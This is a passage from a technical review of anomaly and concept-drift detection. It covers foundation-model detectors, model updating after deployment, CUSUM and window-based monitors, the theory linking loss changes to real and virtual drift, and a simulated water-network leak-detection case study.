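*ChronosAD* (Khan, Capogrosso and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict these results. It used embeddings from another foundation model, Chronos, and reached a ROC-AUC of 0.988 on SWaT, against 0.973 for the best of its eleven comparison methods. Uray and colleagues suggest that the choice of foundation model, benchmark or detector could explain the conflicting results. A more obvious explanation is that ChronosAD learned from labelled anomalies, while the comparison methods were unsupervised. Its result shows that Chronos embeddings can help separate known kinds of anomaly, which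 is a different task from detecting a fault that nobody has recorded.

It is also unclear how much Chronos contributed. Without it, the average ROC-AUC over eleven datasets fell from 0.972 to 0.788. But the score fell only from 0.976 to 0.972 on a dataset of heart recordings, and it fell to 0.083 on one of hand gestures. A lack of information would give a score near 0.5, the level of chance, so something else probably went wrong on the hand gestures dataset.

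Forecasting errors alone can detect some anomalies. *Reverso* (2026) applies a zero-shot forecaster to the UCR Anomaly Archive and ranks the segments of each series by error. A segment overlapping the labelled anomaly was in the top 1% for 35% of the series and in the top 10% for 75%. Random ranking would give roughly 1% and 10%. This test suits forecasters because a single segment with a large error at the edge of the anomaly counts as a detection. Uray and colleagues likewise suggest using foundation models for change-point detection, where the aim is to find the moment of a change, not to label everything after it.

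### Giving the model a record of normal operation

Several newer methods try to prevent foundation models from predicting anomalies well. *Normality Constraint Learning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the foundation model unchanged and trains a small add-on on five normal samples from the target data. The add-on finds the main directions in which the model's features vary during normal operation, shifts new features towards normal values along those directions, and mixes the resulting prediction with the original one. Features that remain far from the normal ones also raise the anomaly score.

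The add-on raised VUS-PR by an average of 41% across eight foundation models and ten datasets. VUS-PR summarises precision and recall over many thresholds, and random scoring gets a value roughly equal to the share of anomalous readings, about 0.12 on SWaT. Seven of the eight models started between 0.12 and 0.19 on SWaT, little better than random, and all eight scored between 0.53 and 0.65 with the add-on. Since very different models ended up with similar scores, most of the gain probably came from the comparison with normal data. The eighth model, Chronos, started at 0.60 and gained little, but Lan, Le and colleagues measured only 0.16 for Chronos on SWaT, so the score depends heavily on the set-up. On the UCR archive, every model stayed below 0.10 even with the add-on.

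*Patch-based Memory Gate Model in Time Series Foundation Model* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adds a memory of normal patterns to a foundation model and keeps it fixed during use, so an anomaly cannot overwrite it. However, the decoder receives both the original encoding of the input and the version rebuilt from memory, so an anomaly can still reach the output through the original encoding.

Another approach is to train a model to output anomaly scores directly instead of using its prediction error. Lan, Le and colleagues trained TimeRCD this way on synthetic series where the same pattern can be normal or anomalous depending on context. A square wave, for example, is normal in a series of square waves but anomalous in a series of spikes. TimeRCD came first among zero-shot models in 38 of 64 comparisons. On SWaT it had an F1 of 0.344, better than TimesFM's 0.228 but well below the 0.560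 of a PCA method fitted to the plant's own data.

TimeRCD uses up to 5,000 readings as context, so it takes longer than TimesFM with 100 readings to treat a fault as normal. But if a fault fills the whole context, neither model has any normal readings to compare it with.

Lan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Anlu*, avoid this by giving the detector a separate record of normal operation along with the data under test. A detector could learn to ignore such a record, so their training data include the same series twice with different records and opposite labels. For instance, a missing pulse is anomalous if the record has a pulse in every cycle, and normal if the record has gaps. A detector that ignores the record must give both copies the same probability p of being anomalous, so its average loss at that point is

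−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p) ≥ log 2 ≈ 0.69

The loss can only fall below 0.69 if the detector uses the record.

On 350 test series, adding the record raised the average VUS-PR from 0.542 to 0.607. Replacing the record with zeros lowered the score to 0.499, which is good evidence that the detector relied on the record's contents. The record came from the start of each series and contained labelled anomalies in 35 of the 350 cases, so the test did not require perfectly clean records. Of these repairs, this one addresses the contaminated input most directly, because a fault that starts today cannot change a record from last month. Someone still has to replace the record when normal operation changes.

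### Learning from unlabelled data after deployment

Suppose a model predicts a constant level and, after each reading, moves that level a tenth of the way towards the reading. If a fault raises the readings by 10 and they stay there, the residuals are 10, 9, 8.1 and so on, and they fall below 1 after 22 updates. The model doesn't take readings as inputs to its forecast, but the updates have trained it to predict the faulty level.

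The usual safeguard is to update only on readings that look normal, such as those with residuals below 3. The model then ignores the jump of 10, and the residual stays at 10. But the residual also stays at 10 if the jump was harmless, such as after the operator installed a new pump, because the model never learns the new normal level. The safeguard also fails for slow faults. If the reading rises by 0.1 at each step, the residual only approaches 1, so every reading passes the filter and the model follows the fault however far it goes. Recalculating the normal reference from recent residuals has the same weakness, because a slow attack can become part of the reference.

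Mao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough*, tested whether a perfect filter would solve the problem. They compared three versions of an autoencoder. One stayed frozen, one updated on readings whose error was below the 95th percentile of errors on normal validation data, and one updated only on readings the benchmark labelled normal. Nobody could deploy the third version, because it needs the labels in advance. They ran 180 combinations of nine datasets, four optimiser settings and five random seeds, and counted a run as a clear gain if its area under the precision–recall curve was more than half a percentage point above the frozen model's.

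The practical filter gave a clear gain in 27 of the 180 combinations and the perfect filter in 90. Updating with the perfect filter gave worse results than the frozen model in 75 combinations, even though in all 180 the updates reduced the reconstruction loss on the readings they used. On average, the perfect filter raised the area by 12 percentage points on SWaT and 45 on GECCO, another water dataset, but lowered it by 9 on Daphnet, a wearable-sensor dataset.

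Contamination is therefore only part of the problem. A lower loss on normal data did not guarantee better detection, as with the CMS Collaboration's autoencoders. On Daphnet, the updates also substantially lowered the anomalies' scores. The exact counts matter less than the pattern, because the 180 combinations come from nine datasets and so are not independent tests.

Other methods restrict the updates further. *When Normality Shifts* (2026) selects likely anomalies as well as likely normal samples, and adapts the model so that the reconstruction error of the likely anomalies stays high. This could help with the problem on Daphnet, but only for anomalies that already have high scores. *CANDI* (2026) freezes the main model and updates only small added modules on selected samples. Mao and colleagues tried a similar design, which gave a clear gain in 7 of 45 combinations, compared with 10 of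 45 for the simple filter.

### The race between adaptation and detection

Updating can hide a change even when every label is correct. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (Minato, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) studied a classifier that predicts each example in a stream, then receives the true label and learns from it. A separate monitor tracks the classifier's errors. The classifier is an adaptive random forest of ten decision trees. Each tree keeps learning from new examples and has an internal drift detector that can replace the tree with a newly trained one.

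The external monitor uses CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Let eₜ be 1 if the classifier is wrong at step t and 0 if it is right, let p₀ be its normal error rate, and let δ be a small tolerance. The monitor computes

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − p₀ − δ)

and raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold λ. In normal operation, the sum tends to fall back to zero. If the error rate jumps by Δe, the sum grows by Δe − δ per step on average, so an alarm takes about λ/(Δe − δ) steps. With a jump of 0.33, a tolerance of 0.01 and a threshold of 50, that is 156 steps.

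This works if the error rate stays high, but the forest is learning in the meantime. Suppose the extra errors last only 60 steps. The mean evidence is then 60 × 0.32 = 19.2, far below 50. Chance could still push the sum higher, so Minato and colleagues derive an upper bound on the probability of an alarm during the transient, the period of extra errors:

P(alarm) ≤ W · exp(−(2/W) · (λ − s₀ − μW)²)

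W is the length of the transient, s₀ is the value of S when the change happens, and μ = Δe − δ. The formula applies when the threshold λ is above s₀ + μW, the starting value plus the mean evidence. The probability of detection falls faster as λ rises further above this value. In this example, with s₀ = 0, the probability is at most about one in a trillion. With a threshold of 25, the bound exceeds 1, so it is uninformative. The bound guarantees at least a 95% chance of a miss only when the threshold is about 34 or higher.

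Minato and colleagues found much the same in simulations. Their monitor, with a threshold of 50, detected none of 100 changes with an error jump of 0.33. To find out why, they replayed the same streams with parts of the adaptation turned off. Ordinary learning in the existing trees accounted for 98.6% of the errors that adaptation removed, and the first tree replacement for only 0.71%. Yet the monitor detected 49 of the 100 changes when they blocked all tree replacements, and 18 when they allowed only the first.

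The small percentage can have a large effect because a frozen forest would keep making extra errors indefinitely. For example, a jump of 0.33 adds 1,320 errors over 4,000 steps, and 0.71% of those is about nine, which makes a real difference to a sum that has to reach 50.

The effect of the jump's size is stranger. With a threshold of 25, the monitor missed:

| Jump in error rate | Changes missed |
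|---|---|
| Below 0.11 | 100% |
| About 0.33 | 8% |
| 0.50 | 96% |

Small jumps produce too little evidence. Large jumps make the forest adapt faster, which shortens the transient, partly because replacements start as soon as one of its ten trees reacts. If the jump doubles but the transient is only a quarter as long, the total evidence halves. The average peak of S rose to about 33 for jumps between 0.19 and 0.25, then fell to 19 for a jump of 0.50.

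Lowering the threshold lets the monitor detect smaller jumps but causes more false alarms. At a threshold of 8, it reliably detected jumps above 0.15, but Minato and colleagues warn that this setting causes far too many false alarms when the classifier's normal error rate is above zero. They found that a threshold of about 22 worked for jumps between 0.20 and 0.40. For jumps below 0.12, no threshold could detect the change while keeping false alarms within the limit they set.

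On real data with a substantial normal error rate, the main failure was false alarms. In one stream of insect recordings with a single labelled change, a related cumulative monitor raised 86 alarms with the adaptive forest and 7 with a single non-adaptive tree. Minato and colleagues attribute the excess to unnecessary tree replacements, because each new tree makes extra errors at first. Their experiments used decision trees and mostly abrupt changes, so it is unclear how strong the effect is for neural networks or gradual drift.

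### When somebody has to be told

Whether adaptation is a problem depends on what the model is for. A water company may use a demand forecast to decide how hard to run its pumps. If a leak adds to the flow, a forecast that adapts will keep the pumps at the right level, and its error will stay low. This is what the company wants for pump scheduling, but if it uses the same error to look for leaks, it will miss this one.

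The company can run an adaptive model for forecasts and a frozen one for alarms. If the frozen model's error rises while the adaptive model's stays low, the data have changed in a way that the adaptive model could learn. Running both costs little more than running one, but comparing their errors does not show whether the change is a leak or a new housing estate. The frozen model also becomes outdated, and the gains that Mao and colleagues found on SWaT and GECCO suggest that never updating a model can hurt its performance. An engineer could replace the frozen model at set times after checking that the plant is healthy. The new frozen model could then have learned a slow fault only if the engineer's check missed it.

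Changing the monitor is the other option. Minato and colleagues compared two monitors on simulated financial data, with an adaptive forest and with one that had no internal drift detectors. Out of 1,080 changes, they detected:

| External monitor | Adaptive forest | Non-adaptive forest |
|---|---|---|
| Page–Hinkley (cumulative) | 0 | 913 |
| ADWIN (compares windows) | 1,063 | 959 |

ADWIN compares the average error in an older and a newer part of a window, so a short burst of errors can be enough to trigger an alarm. With such a monitor, the model can keep adapting, which matters because the non-adaptive forest's accuracy was about 24 percentage points lower than the adaptive one's after the largest simulated change. However, the financial streams had no errors before the change. KSWIN, another window-based monitor, detected every change in them but raised eight or nine false alarms per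 thousand steps on streams that normally contain some errors.

A detector that monitors the inputs instead of the errors would not have to catch drift before the classifier adapts, because adapting does not change the inputs. However, it would miss real drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. An operator could also monitor the model's updates, but tree replacements are a poor alarm signal because the forest makes about one every 170 steps even when nothing has changed.

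Minato and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a design in which the external monitor controls when the classifier can adapt. Delaying only the tree replacements would not be enough, because the monitor still missed half the changes when every replacement was blocked. The system would also have to slow or postpone ordinary learning until the monitor raised an alarm, so its predictions would stay worse for longer after each change.

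## When a change in loss means a change in the world

A frozen predictor cannot adapt to an anomaly, so apart from chance, its loss changes only if the data change. But many changes in the data can raise the loss, and other changes can offset each other and leave it the same.

For squared loss, a short formula shows how this happens. Let mₜ(x) be the true relation at time t, meaning the average of the target Y when the inputs are x. The expected loss of a predictor f is

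Lₜ(f) = Eₜ[(f(X) − mₜ(X))²] + Eₜ[Varₜ(Y | X)]

The first term is the squared distance between the predictor and the true relation, averaged over the inputs that currently occur. The second is the noise, the variation in the target that the inputs do not explain. The formula follows from splitting the residual Y − f(X) into Y − mₜ(X) and mₜ(X) − f(X), then squaring the sum and averaging. The cross term disappears because Y − mₜ(X) has mean zero for any given inputs.

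No model with the same inputs can reduce the noise, which includes more than gauge error. In a water network without household meters, for example, unmeasured demand adds to the noise of every pressure prediction.

### One number, several causes

Suppose a virtual sensor matches the true relation exactly, and the units of pressure make the noise variance 1.00. The distance is 0, so the loss is 1.00. A leak then lowers the target by 0.6 for any given readings at the other gauges, which adds 0.6² = 0.36 to the loss. In the same week the schools close for the summer, demand becomes steadier, and the noise variance falls to 0.64. The loss is still 1.00. In a different week there is no leak, but a worn gauge raises the noise variance to 1.50:

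| Week | Distance | Noise | Loss | Loss of the best new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Leak and steadier demand | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Worn gauge | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

A loss-based detector misses the leak and raises an alarm for the worn gauge. The company may want to know about the gauge, but retraining the model would not help, because the current model is still the best one. The gauge's extra noise counts as real drift because it changes P(Y|X), but it does not change the average of Y that the model predicts.

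A monitor that tracked the mean residual as well as the loss would detect this leak, because the mean moves from 0 to −0.6. It would not detect a change that raises the target by 0.6 for half the inputs and lowers it by 0.6 for the other half.

A change in the inputs alone can also raise the loss. Suppose a predictor's squared error averages 0.1 when demand is low and 0.9 when demand is high. If demand is low 90% of the time, the loss is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. In the tourist season, demand is high half the time and the loss almost triples to 0.50, although the model is as accurate as before in each condition. Retraining on the new data could help if the model fits high demand badly because it had few examples, but it cannot lower error that comes from noise.

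Loss-based detectors also usually miss changes that lower the loss. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) describes drift detection as a one-sided problem, because detectors respond only to significant increases in error. If the noise variance in the week of the leak fell to 0.50, the loss would drop from 1.00 to 0.86. Such a detector would not raise an alarm, although a new model could reach a loss of 0.50.

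### Four definitions of model drift

Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022), in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning*, work out when a change in loss does show that a model needs retraining. They compare two periods and consider a fixed class of models, such as all linear classifiers. They distinguish four things that can happen between the periods:

| Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|
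| Strong model drift | No single model in the class is close to optimal in both periods |
| Weak model drift | Some model that is close to optimal in the first period is not in the second |
| Drift of the training result | In the second period, a model trained on the first does worse than one trained on the second |
| Drift of the loss | Some model that is close to optimal in the first period has a higher loss in the second |

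Let L₁ and L₂ be the losses in the two periods, and O₁ and O₂ the optimal losses. Strong model drift means that, for some margin C > 0, every model f in the class has L₁(f) > O₁ + C or L₂(f) > O₂ + C. The other definitions use a margin in the same way.

Strong model drift implies weak model drift, but not the reverse. In the earlier example where gauges A, B and C always matched, a model could predict C from A alone or from the average of A and B. Both models had zero loss until gauge B failed. The failure caused weak model drift because the average stopped working, but not strong model drift, because the model that uses only A is optimal both before and after the failure. An operator who happened to have that model would not need to retrain.

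If a training algorithm is consistent, meaning that its loss gets as close as desired to the optimal loss given enough data, then strong model drift implies drift of the training result, which implies weak model drift. If the loss is also bounded and has only one best model, the three are equivalent. In that case, any two consistent algorithms for the same model class need retraining in the same situations.

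Hinder and colleagues relate weak model drift to drift of the loss, which is what a loss-based detector monitors. They prove that weak model drift implies drift of the loss if the optimal loss does not fall, and that drift of the loss implies weak model drift if the optimal loss does not rise. Their Theorem 3 combines these results to show that, if the optimal loss is constant and the algorithm is consistent, the old model's loss rises exactly when retraining would help.

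The reason is easy to see from an identity that holds for any model f:

L₂(f) − L₁(f) = [L₂(f) − O₂] + [O₂ − O₁] − [L₁(f) − O₁]

The first bracket is what the operator could gain by replacing f with the best model for the second period. The second is the change in the optimal loss. The third is how far f was from optimal in the first period, which is close to zero if a consistent algorithm trained f on plenty of data. If the optimal loss is also constant, only the first bracket remains, and the rise in loss equals the gain from retraining.

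In the week of the leak, the gain is 0.36 and the change in optimal loss is −0.36, so they cancel and the detector registers no change. In the week of the worn gauge, the gain is 0 and the entire 0.50 rise in loss comes from the optimal loss.

In *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, Vaquet and Hinder (2026) summarise the earlier result as saying that updating helps only if the optimal loss is constant. That is too strong, because the optimal loss fell in the week of the leak and updating would still lower the loss by 0.36. The theorem gives a condition for the old model's loss to be a reliable signal, not for retraining to help.

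An operator cannot check this condition from the old model's loss alone. A physicist may have good reason to think that a gauge's electrical noise is stable, but much of the noise in a pressure prediction comes from how people use water, which changes with the season. The obvious way to estimate the new optimal loss is to train a new model on recent data and test it on other recent data. The operator can then decide whether to retrain by comparing the two models' losses on that test data.

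### Real drift and simple models

Hinder and colleagues' Theorem 1 connects strong model drift, which concerns a class of models, to real drift, which concerns the data. Under the theorem, one occurs if and only if the other does when the target is 0 or 1, the models output probabilities, the loss is squared error, and the class is universal, meaning that it can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired.

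The best model under squared loss is the average of Y given X. If P(Y|X) does not change, that average is optimal in every period, and a universal class contains a model close to it. When Y can only be 0 or 1, the average is the probability that Y is 1, which fully determines P(Y|X), so any change in P(Y|X) also changes the average. The theorem would fail for a continuous target, such as a pressure, because a worn gauge can change the noise, and therefore P(Y|X), without changing the average. The proof in the paper's appendix uses "virtual drift" three times where the term should be "real drift".

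Without a universal class, virtual drift can make a model useless. Hinder and colleagues show this with the XOR problem, a standard example of something that linear classifiers cannot learn. Each input is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1, and the label is positive if both have the same sign and negative otherwise. In the first period, the first number is always negative. In the second, it is always positive:

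| Period | First number | Second number | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negative | Negative | Positive |
| 1 | Negative | Positive | Negative |
| 2 | Positive | Negative | Negative |
| 2 | Positive | Positive | Positive |

In the first period, a linear classifier can get every label right by predicting "positive" when the second number is negative. In the second period, that classifier is wrong every time. The optimal loss is zero in both periods, so Theorem 3 applies, and the jump in loss from 0 to 1 correctly shows that the classifier needs retraining. But the rule that produces the labels never changed, so the jump does not indicate real drift.

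The same thing happens with the earlier straight line, y = x − 1/6, which fits y = x² on [0, 1] with a loss of 1/180. If the inputs move to [1, 2], the loss of that line rises to 1.34. The best line for the new inputs is y = 3x − 13/6, which also has a loss of 1/180.

According to Hinder and colleagues, virtual drift cannot cause strong model drift for decision trees or nearest-neighbour classifiers, because these can represent the whole rule at once. Either kind of model may still fail in the second period if it was trained only on the first. In the XOR problem, for example, a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the first period would misclassify almost everything in the second, because the closest training examples lie just across the boundary and have the opposite label. It can be updated by adding the new data to the old, whereas a linear classifier has to be retrained without the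 old data.

The XOR example also exposes a problem with the definition of real drift. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection* that comparing P(Y|X = x) between two periods makes sense only if the input x can occur in both. No input in the XOR problem can, so nobody could tell from the data alone whether the rule had changed.

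Real drift can also go unnoticed when the model is simple. Suppose a classifier predicts that a pump needs service if its vibration exceeds a cut-off, and that six levels of vibration are equally common. In the first year, pumps at levels 1, 4, 5 and 6 need service. In the second year, only those at levels 4 and 5 do. The right answer has changed for a third of the pumps. But in both years the best cut-off is between levels 3 and 4 and is wrong for one level in six, so neither the best model nor its loss has changed.

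The 2023 paper proves that such cases exist for every class of binary classifiers with a finite VC dimension d, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. On any set of more than 4(d + 1) points, there is real drift that changes neither the best model nor its loss. The proof is a counting argument. For cut-offs, d = 1, so nine points are enough. Nine points can be labelled in 2⁹ = 512 ways, but there are only 10 distinct cut-offs and 10 possible numbers of errors, which give at most 100 combinations. Some different labellings must therefore share both the best cut-off and its error. The theorem also covers the opposite failure, in which virtual drift on at most d + 1 points changes the best model.

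These existence proofs do not show how often real plants drift this way, but they do rule out a loss-based detector that works for every kind of real drift. The paper also shows that detecting real drift by any method amounts to testing whether the target is independent of time once the inputs are known, and it cites a result by Shah and Peters that no useful test of this kind works for all distributions. Detecting drift without distinguishing real from virtual is easier, and a universal detector for that exists, given enough data.

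### Old and new errors that cancel out

The loss can also stay the same because a model that was already wrong becomes wrong in a different way. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty*, prove that this can happen with the inputs and the model unchanged and no noise at all. If the true relation changes from c(x) to c(x) + Δ(x), the squared loss of a model h changes by

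E[Δ(X)² + 2Δ(X)(c(X) − h(X))]

The change in loss is zero if, for example, the model was 0.3 too high everywhere and the true relation rises by 0.6. The model is then 0.3 too low, and its loss is 0.09 both before and after the change. A perfect model would have a loss of zero in both periods. Theorem 3 does not apply here because it requires the old model to start close to optimal.

A classifier's error rate stays the same if drift makes as many predictions right as it makes wrong. For example, a classifier with a 10% error rate could become right on half of its former errors and wrong on an equal number of cases it used to get right.

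Lu and colleagues propose monitoring the total probability that a classifier assigns to the wrong answers. Suppose this probability is below 0.1 for half of the predictions, which are right, and above 0.9 for the other half, which are wrong. If the values move to between 0.1 and 0.2 and between 0.8 and 0.9, the error rate is still 50%, but a histogram of the values changes. With classifiers that kept learning, their detector gave the highest accuracy in 17 of 24 combinations of dataset and classifier. It still needs the true labels and can miss drift. If a two-class classifier is always 90% confident, the value is 0.1 for every correct prediction and 0.9 for every wrong one, so a drift that corrects as many predictions as it spoils leaves the histogram unchanged.

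### What happens to accuracy in experiments

Hinder and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of each kind of drift on eight synthetic and three real datasets. They shuffled the real datasets to remove any unknown drift, then created real drift by switching labels and virtual drift by dividing the input space with a random decision tree. They trained eight types of model, from linear classifiers to random forests, and repeated everything 1,000 times.

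Both real and virtual drift significantly lowered accuracy for almost every combination of model and dataset, except that the effect of virtual drift was unclear for two linear models on one synthetic dataset. The two kinds together did more harm than virtual drift alone. With 1,000 repetitions, even a small effect can be statistically significant, so these results show that virtual drift regularly raises the loss, but not that the increase always matters in practice.

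They also trained models on the combined data from before and after the drift. After virtual drift, the extra data helped decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers most, and did not help linear models or naive Bayes. The theory predicts this, because only flexible models can represent both parts of the input space at once.

The switched labels may have made real drift look worse than it usually is. In *Real vs. Virtual Drift*, Hinder, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2026) extracted drift from five real data streams and compared it with drift in five synthetic ones. On synthetic data, real drift did much more harm than virtual drift. On real data, both effects were much weaker, and virtual drift was slightly more harmful for every type of model except support vector machines, even though the researchers had strengthened only the real drift with switched labels. If this holds in general, a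 rise in loss on real data is weak evidence of real drift, because changes in the inputs are at least as likely to cause it.

The 2023 paper tested complete detectors. Its streams had six blocks of 250 examples, with several changes that were purely virtual and one that also included real drift. One of the systems combined an ensemble of decision trees with HDDM, a detector that monitors the error rate. The researchers divided each block in half and counted the halves with an alarm, averaged over 200 runs:

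| Dataset | No new drift (at most 7) | Real drift (at most 1) | Virtual drift only (at most 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAGGER (synthetic) | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Weather (real) | 0.88 | 0.92 | 1.62 |
| Forest cover (real) | 1.06 | 0.48 | 1.58 |
| SEA (synthetic) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The same system was almost perfect at detecting drift on STAGGER and useless on SEA. On the weather data, it usually detected the real drift, but most of its alarms came at other times. An operator who tested it only on STAGGER would greatly overestimate how well it detects drift.

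### Why an upper bound does not measure drift

Learning theory seems to offer a closer connection between loss and drift. For any model f in a class H,

L₂(f) ≤ L₁(f) + sup |L₂(h) − L₁(h)|

where the supremum, the largest possible value, is over all models h in H. The last term is called the discrepancy. The later loss is therefore at most the earlier loss plus the discrepancy. The proof takes one line, because f is one of the models in H and the change in its loss cannot exceed the largest change.

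Research on domain adaptation, where a model trained on one kind of data has to work on another, uses similar bounds. The best-known is by Ben-David and colleagues:

later error ≤ earlier error + ½d + λ

Here ½d is the largest change between the two periods in how often any two models in the class disagree. It depends only on the inputs, so an engineer can estimate it without labels. λ is the lowest total error of any single model over the two periods. Strong model drift means that λ exceeds the sum of the two optimal losses by some margin, because no single model does well in both periods. In the XOR problem, λ is large for linear classifiers although both optimal losses are zero. Estimating λ requires labels from the later period.

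Such bounds guarantee that the loss cannot rise much if the discrepancy is small. They do not show that the discrepancy is small if the loss is stable. The discrepancy is a supremum over a set of values, and the change in the deployed model's loss is only one of them, so it gives a lower bound on the discrepancy. If the loss has not changed, that lower bound is zero, which is true of any discrepancy.

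In the week of the leak, for example, the deployed model's loss did not change. But a model that always predicted 2 higher than the old true relation would have had a loss of 5.00 before the leak and 2.6² + 0.64 = 7.40 after it. If the class contains that model, the discrepancy is at least 7.40 − 5.00 = 2.40.

Knowing the exact discrepancy would not settle whether to retrain either. The worn gauge adds 0.50 to the loss of every model, so the discrepancy is 0.50, but the same model is still the best. Hinder and colleagues (2022) make a similar point about kernel-based classifiers. For these, the discrepancy equals the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that distribution-based detectors use to compare two samples and that can be large even if the boundary between the classes has not moved. They add that the bound describes the worst possible outcome of a drift, which is unlikely in practice,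 and that few algorithms for drifting data use the bound. Most compare the current loss with past loss.

### The case for watching the loss

When the aim is to keep a predictor accurate, the loss measures what the operator cares about. If a water company schedules its pumps using a demand forecast and the forecast's loss rises from 0.18 to 0.50, the schedule is getting worse, whatever the reason. Even if retraining cannot help, the company can keep extra water in its tanks. It can usually ignore a change in the data that leaves the loss low.

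According to Khan and Sadaoui, the main advantages of loss-based detectors are that they are directly linked to predictive performance and their results are easy to interpret. They say distribution-based detectors can find drift before it affects the model, but may need a lot of data, are more prone to false alarms and can take more computation.

Khan and Sadaoui list the need for labels as a disadvantage of loss-based detection. This hardly matters for a forecaster or a virtual sensor, because the gauge supplies the true value within minutes. It matters much more for a classifier whose labels arrive months later or never, so researchers also try to estimate a model's error without labels.

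Theorem 3 supports this use of the loss as long as the optimal loss is roughly constant. The experimental support is more mixed. Vaquet and Hinder tested three kinds of classifier with three detectors on 500 streams from each of four synthetic sources. Each stream had one abrupt real drift. The classifiers learned continuously and were reset after each alarm. On Sine, where the drift reverses the labels, detecting it clearly helped. On SEA, where the drift is mild, streams with a correct alarm had higher error than streams without one, and even a perfect detector did about as well as no detector.

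More false alarms went with higher error in 26 of the 36 combinations of classifier, detector and source, and with lower error in two. This is only a correlation, and a stream that is harder by chance could produce more of both. The 2023 paper had already tested the effect directly by resetting classifiers at fixed intervals on streams without drift, and more frequent resets lowered accuracy.

Retraining can also be a waste of labels. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, compared never retraining with retraining after every alarm, at a cost of 2,000 labels each time:

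| Change in the data | Accuracy without retraining | Accuracy with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Real drift (SEA) | 0.867 | 0.917 |
| Real drift (STAGGER) | 0.604 | 0.862 |
| Virtual drift only | 0.894 | 0.896 |

Detectors that monitored the error rate raised alarms in all three settings, so the operator could not learn from them that the last 2,000 labels would be of almost no use. Oda's alternative trains two classifiers to predict which period an example comes from, one using the inputs alone and one using the inputs and the target. If the second does no better than the first, P(Y|X) has probably not changed. On these streams, the method separated the two kinds of drift without error, but it needed 500 to 1,650 examples. It labels the two periods incomparable when they have almost no inputs in common, as in the XOR problem.

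Some operators may not need a drift detector. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) compared classifiers on eleven data streams, mostly from real applications. An adaptive random forest with built-in drift detectors did best on average, but ordinary random forests retrained at fixed intervals did nearly as well. When the adaptive methods were updated on the same schedule, one of the two ordinary forests was the most accurate on every stream. Regular retraining takes more computation, but it doesn't depend on the loss being a good signal of drift.

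An operator who cannot retrain that often can wait until the loss rises, train one candidate model on recent data, compare it with the old model on other recent data, and keep the better one. In the week of the worn gauge, the candidate would do no better and the operator would keep the old model. Waiting for the loss to rise would miss the leak, because the loss never rises that week, so an occasional scheduled comparison is still worthwhile. There must also be enough recent data. In the 2023 paper's experiments, nearly all the classifiers needed about 200 examples before their accuracy levelled off.

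A leak detector has to catch leaks that barely affect the forecast and ignore holidays that ruin it. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer conclude in their survey that loss-based detection is generally unsuitable for monitoring, because how loss relates to real drift depends heavily on the model class and the set-up. Vaquet and colleagues likewise recommend distribution-based detectors for monitoring, but because most of the leading published methods for finding leaks rely on residuals, they tested both kinds on simulated leaks.

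## A test case: finding leaks in a water network

Vaquet and colleagues simulated 364 days in the largest district of L-Town, which has 29 pressure gauges read every 15 minutes. They ran the simulation first without leaks and then with a hole in one pipe, repeating the leak simulation for every pipe and for holes of 7, 11, 15 and 19 millimetres. Each leak stayed open until the end of its simulation.

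Vrachimis, Eliades and colleagues (2022), in *Battle of the Leakage Detection and Isolation Methods*, describe the L-Town benchmark and a leak model that turns these diameters into flows. The flow is proportional to the area of the hole and to the square root of the pressure. The table uses a pressure of 25 metres, which is typical for L-Town, and an average inflow of 180 cubic metres an hour. The last two columns summarise how well the models of Vaquet and colleagues detected each size:

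| Hole | Flow (m³ per hour) | Share of inflow | Forecasters | Virtual sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 mm | 2.3 | 1.3% | Chance | Barely above chance |
| 11 mm | 5.7 | 3.2% | Near chance | Barely above chance |
| 15 mm | 10.6 | 5.9% | Weak | Useful |
| 19 mm | 17.0 | 9.4% | Weak | Useful |

Vrachimis and colleagues class any leak below 5% of the inflow as a background leak, which can go unnoticed for a long time. Residuals were therefore of little use for finding the leaks that nobody would report.

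### Scoring one moment at a time

Vaquet and colleagues trained each model on two consecutive weeks without a leak and then froze it. They used nearest neighbours, random forests, and linear and polynomial ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. They computed each model's squared error at every time step in the rest of the leak-free year and in the years with a leak. They then used the ROC-AUC to measure how well the error at a single time step distinguished the years with a leak from the leak-free year.

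The forecasters' average error with a 7 mm leak was almost the same as without one. The virtual sensors had much lower errors, and simple linear models did best, but small leaks hardly changed these errors either. Vaquet and colleagues conclude that the models "generalize too well" to data outside the training distribution.

The way the test labels errors may have lowered all the scores. According to the data description, each leak starts at some point during the year, but the procedure counts errors from the entire year as errors with a leak. If a leak began halfway through the year, half of those errors came from a healthy network, and even a perfect detector would have a ROC-AUC of only 0.75.

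The forecasters' behaviour has a simpler explanation than good generalisation. Vaquet and colleagues fitted an elastic net, a linear model that sets most of its weights to zero, to find out which past readings mattered. It used four: the latest reading and those from one day, one week and two weeks earlier. Two weeks after a leak starts, all four come from the leaking network, so a constant drop in pressure leaves almost no residual if the four weights add up to about 1.

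Virtual sensors use no earlier readings, so this cannot explain their results. Part of a leak's effect cancels out of the residual because pressure also falls at neighbouring gauges. The rest remains, but it may be too small to stand out in a single reading.

### Comparing one week with the next

Most of the distribution-based detectors in the study take two windows of readings and test whether both come from the same distribution.

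The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one gauge at a time. For every pressure x, it calculates the share of readings below x in each window, F₁(x) and F₂(x), and takes the largest difference:

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

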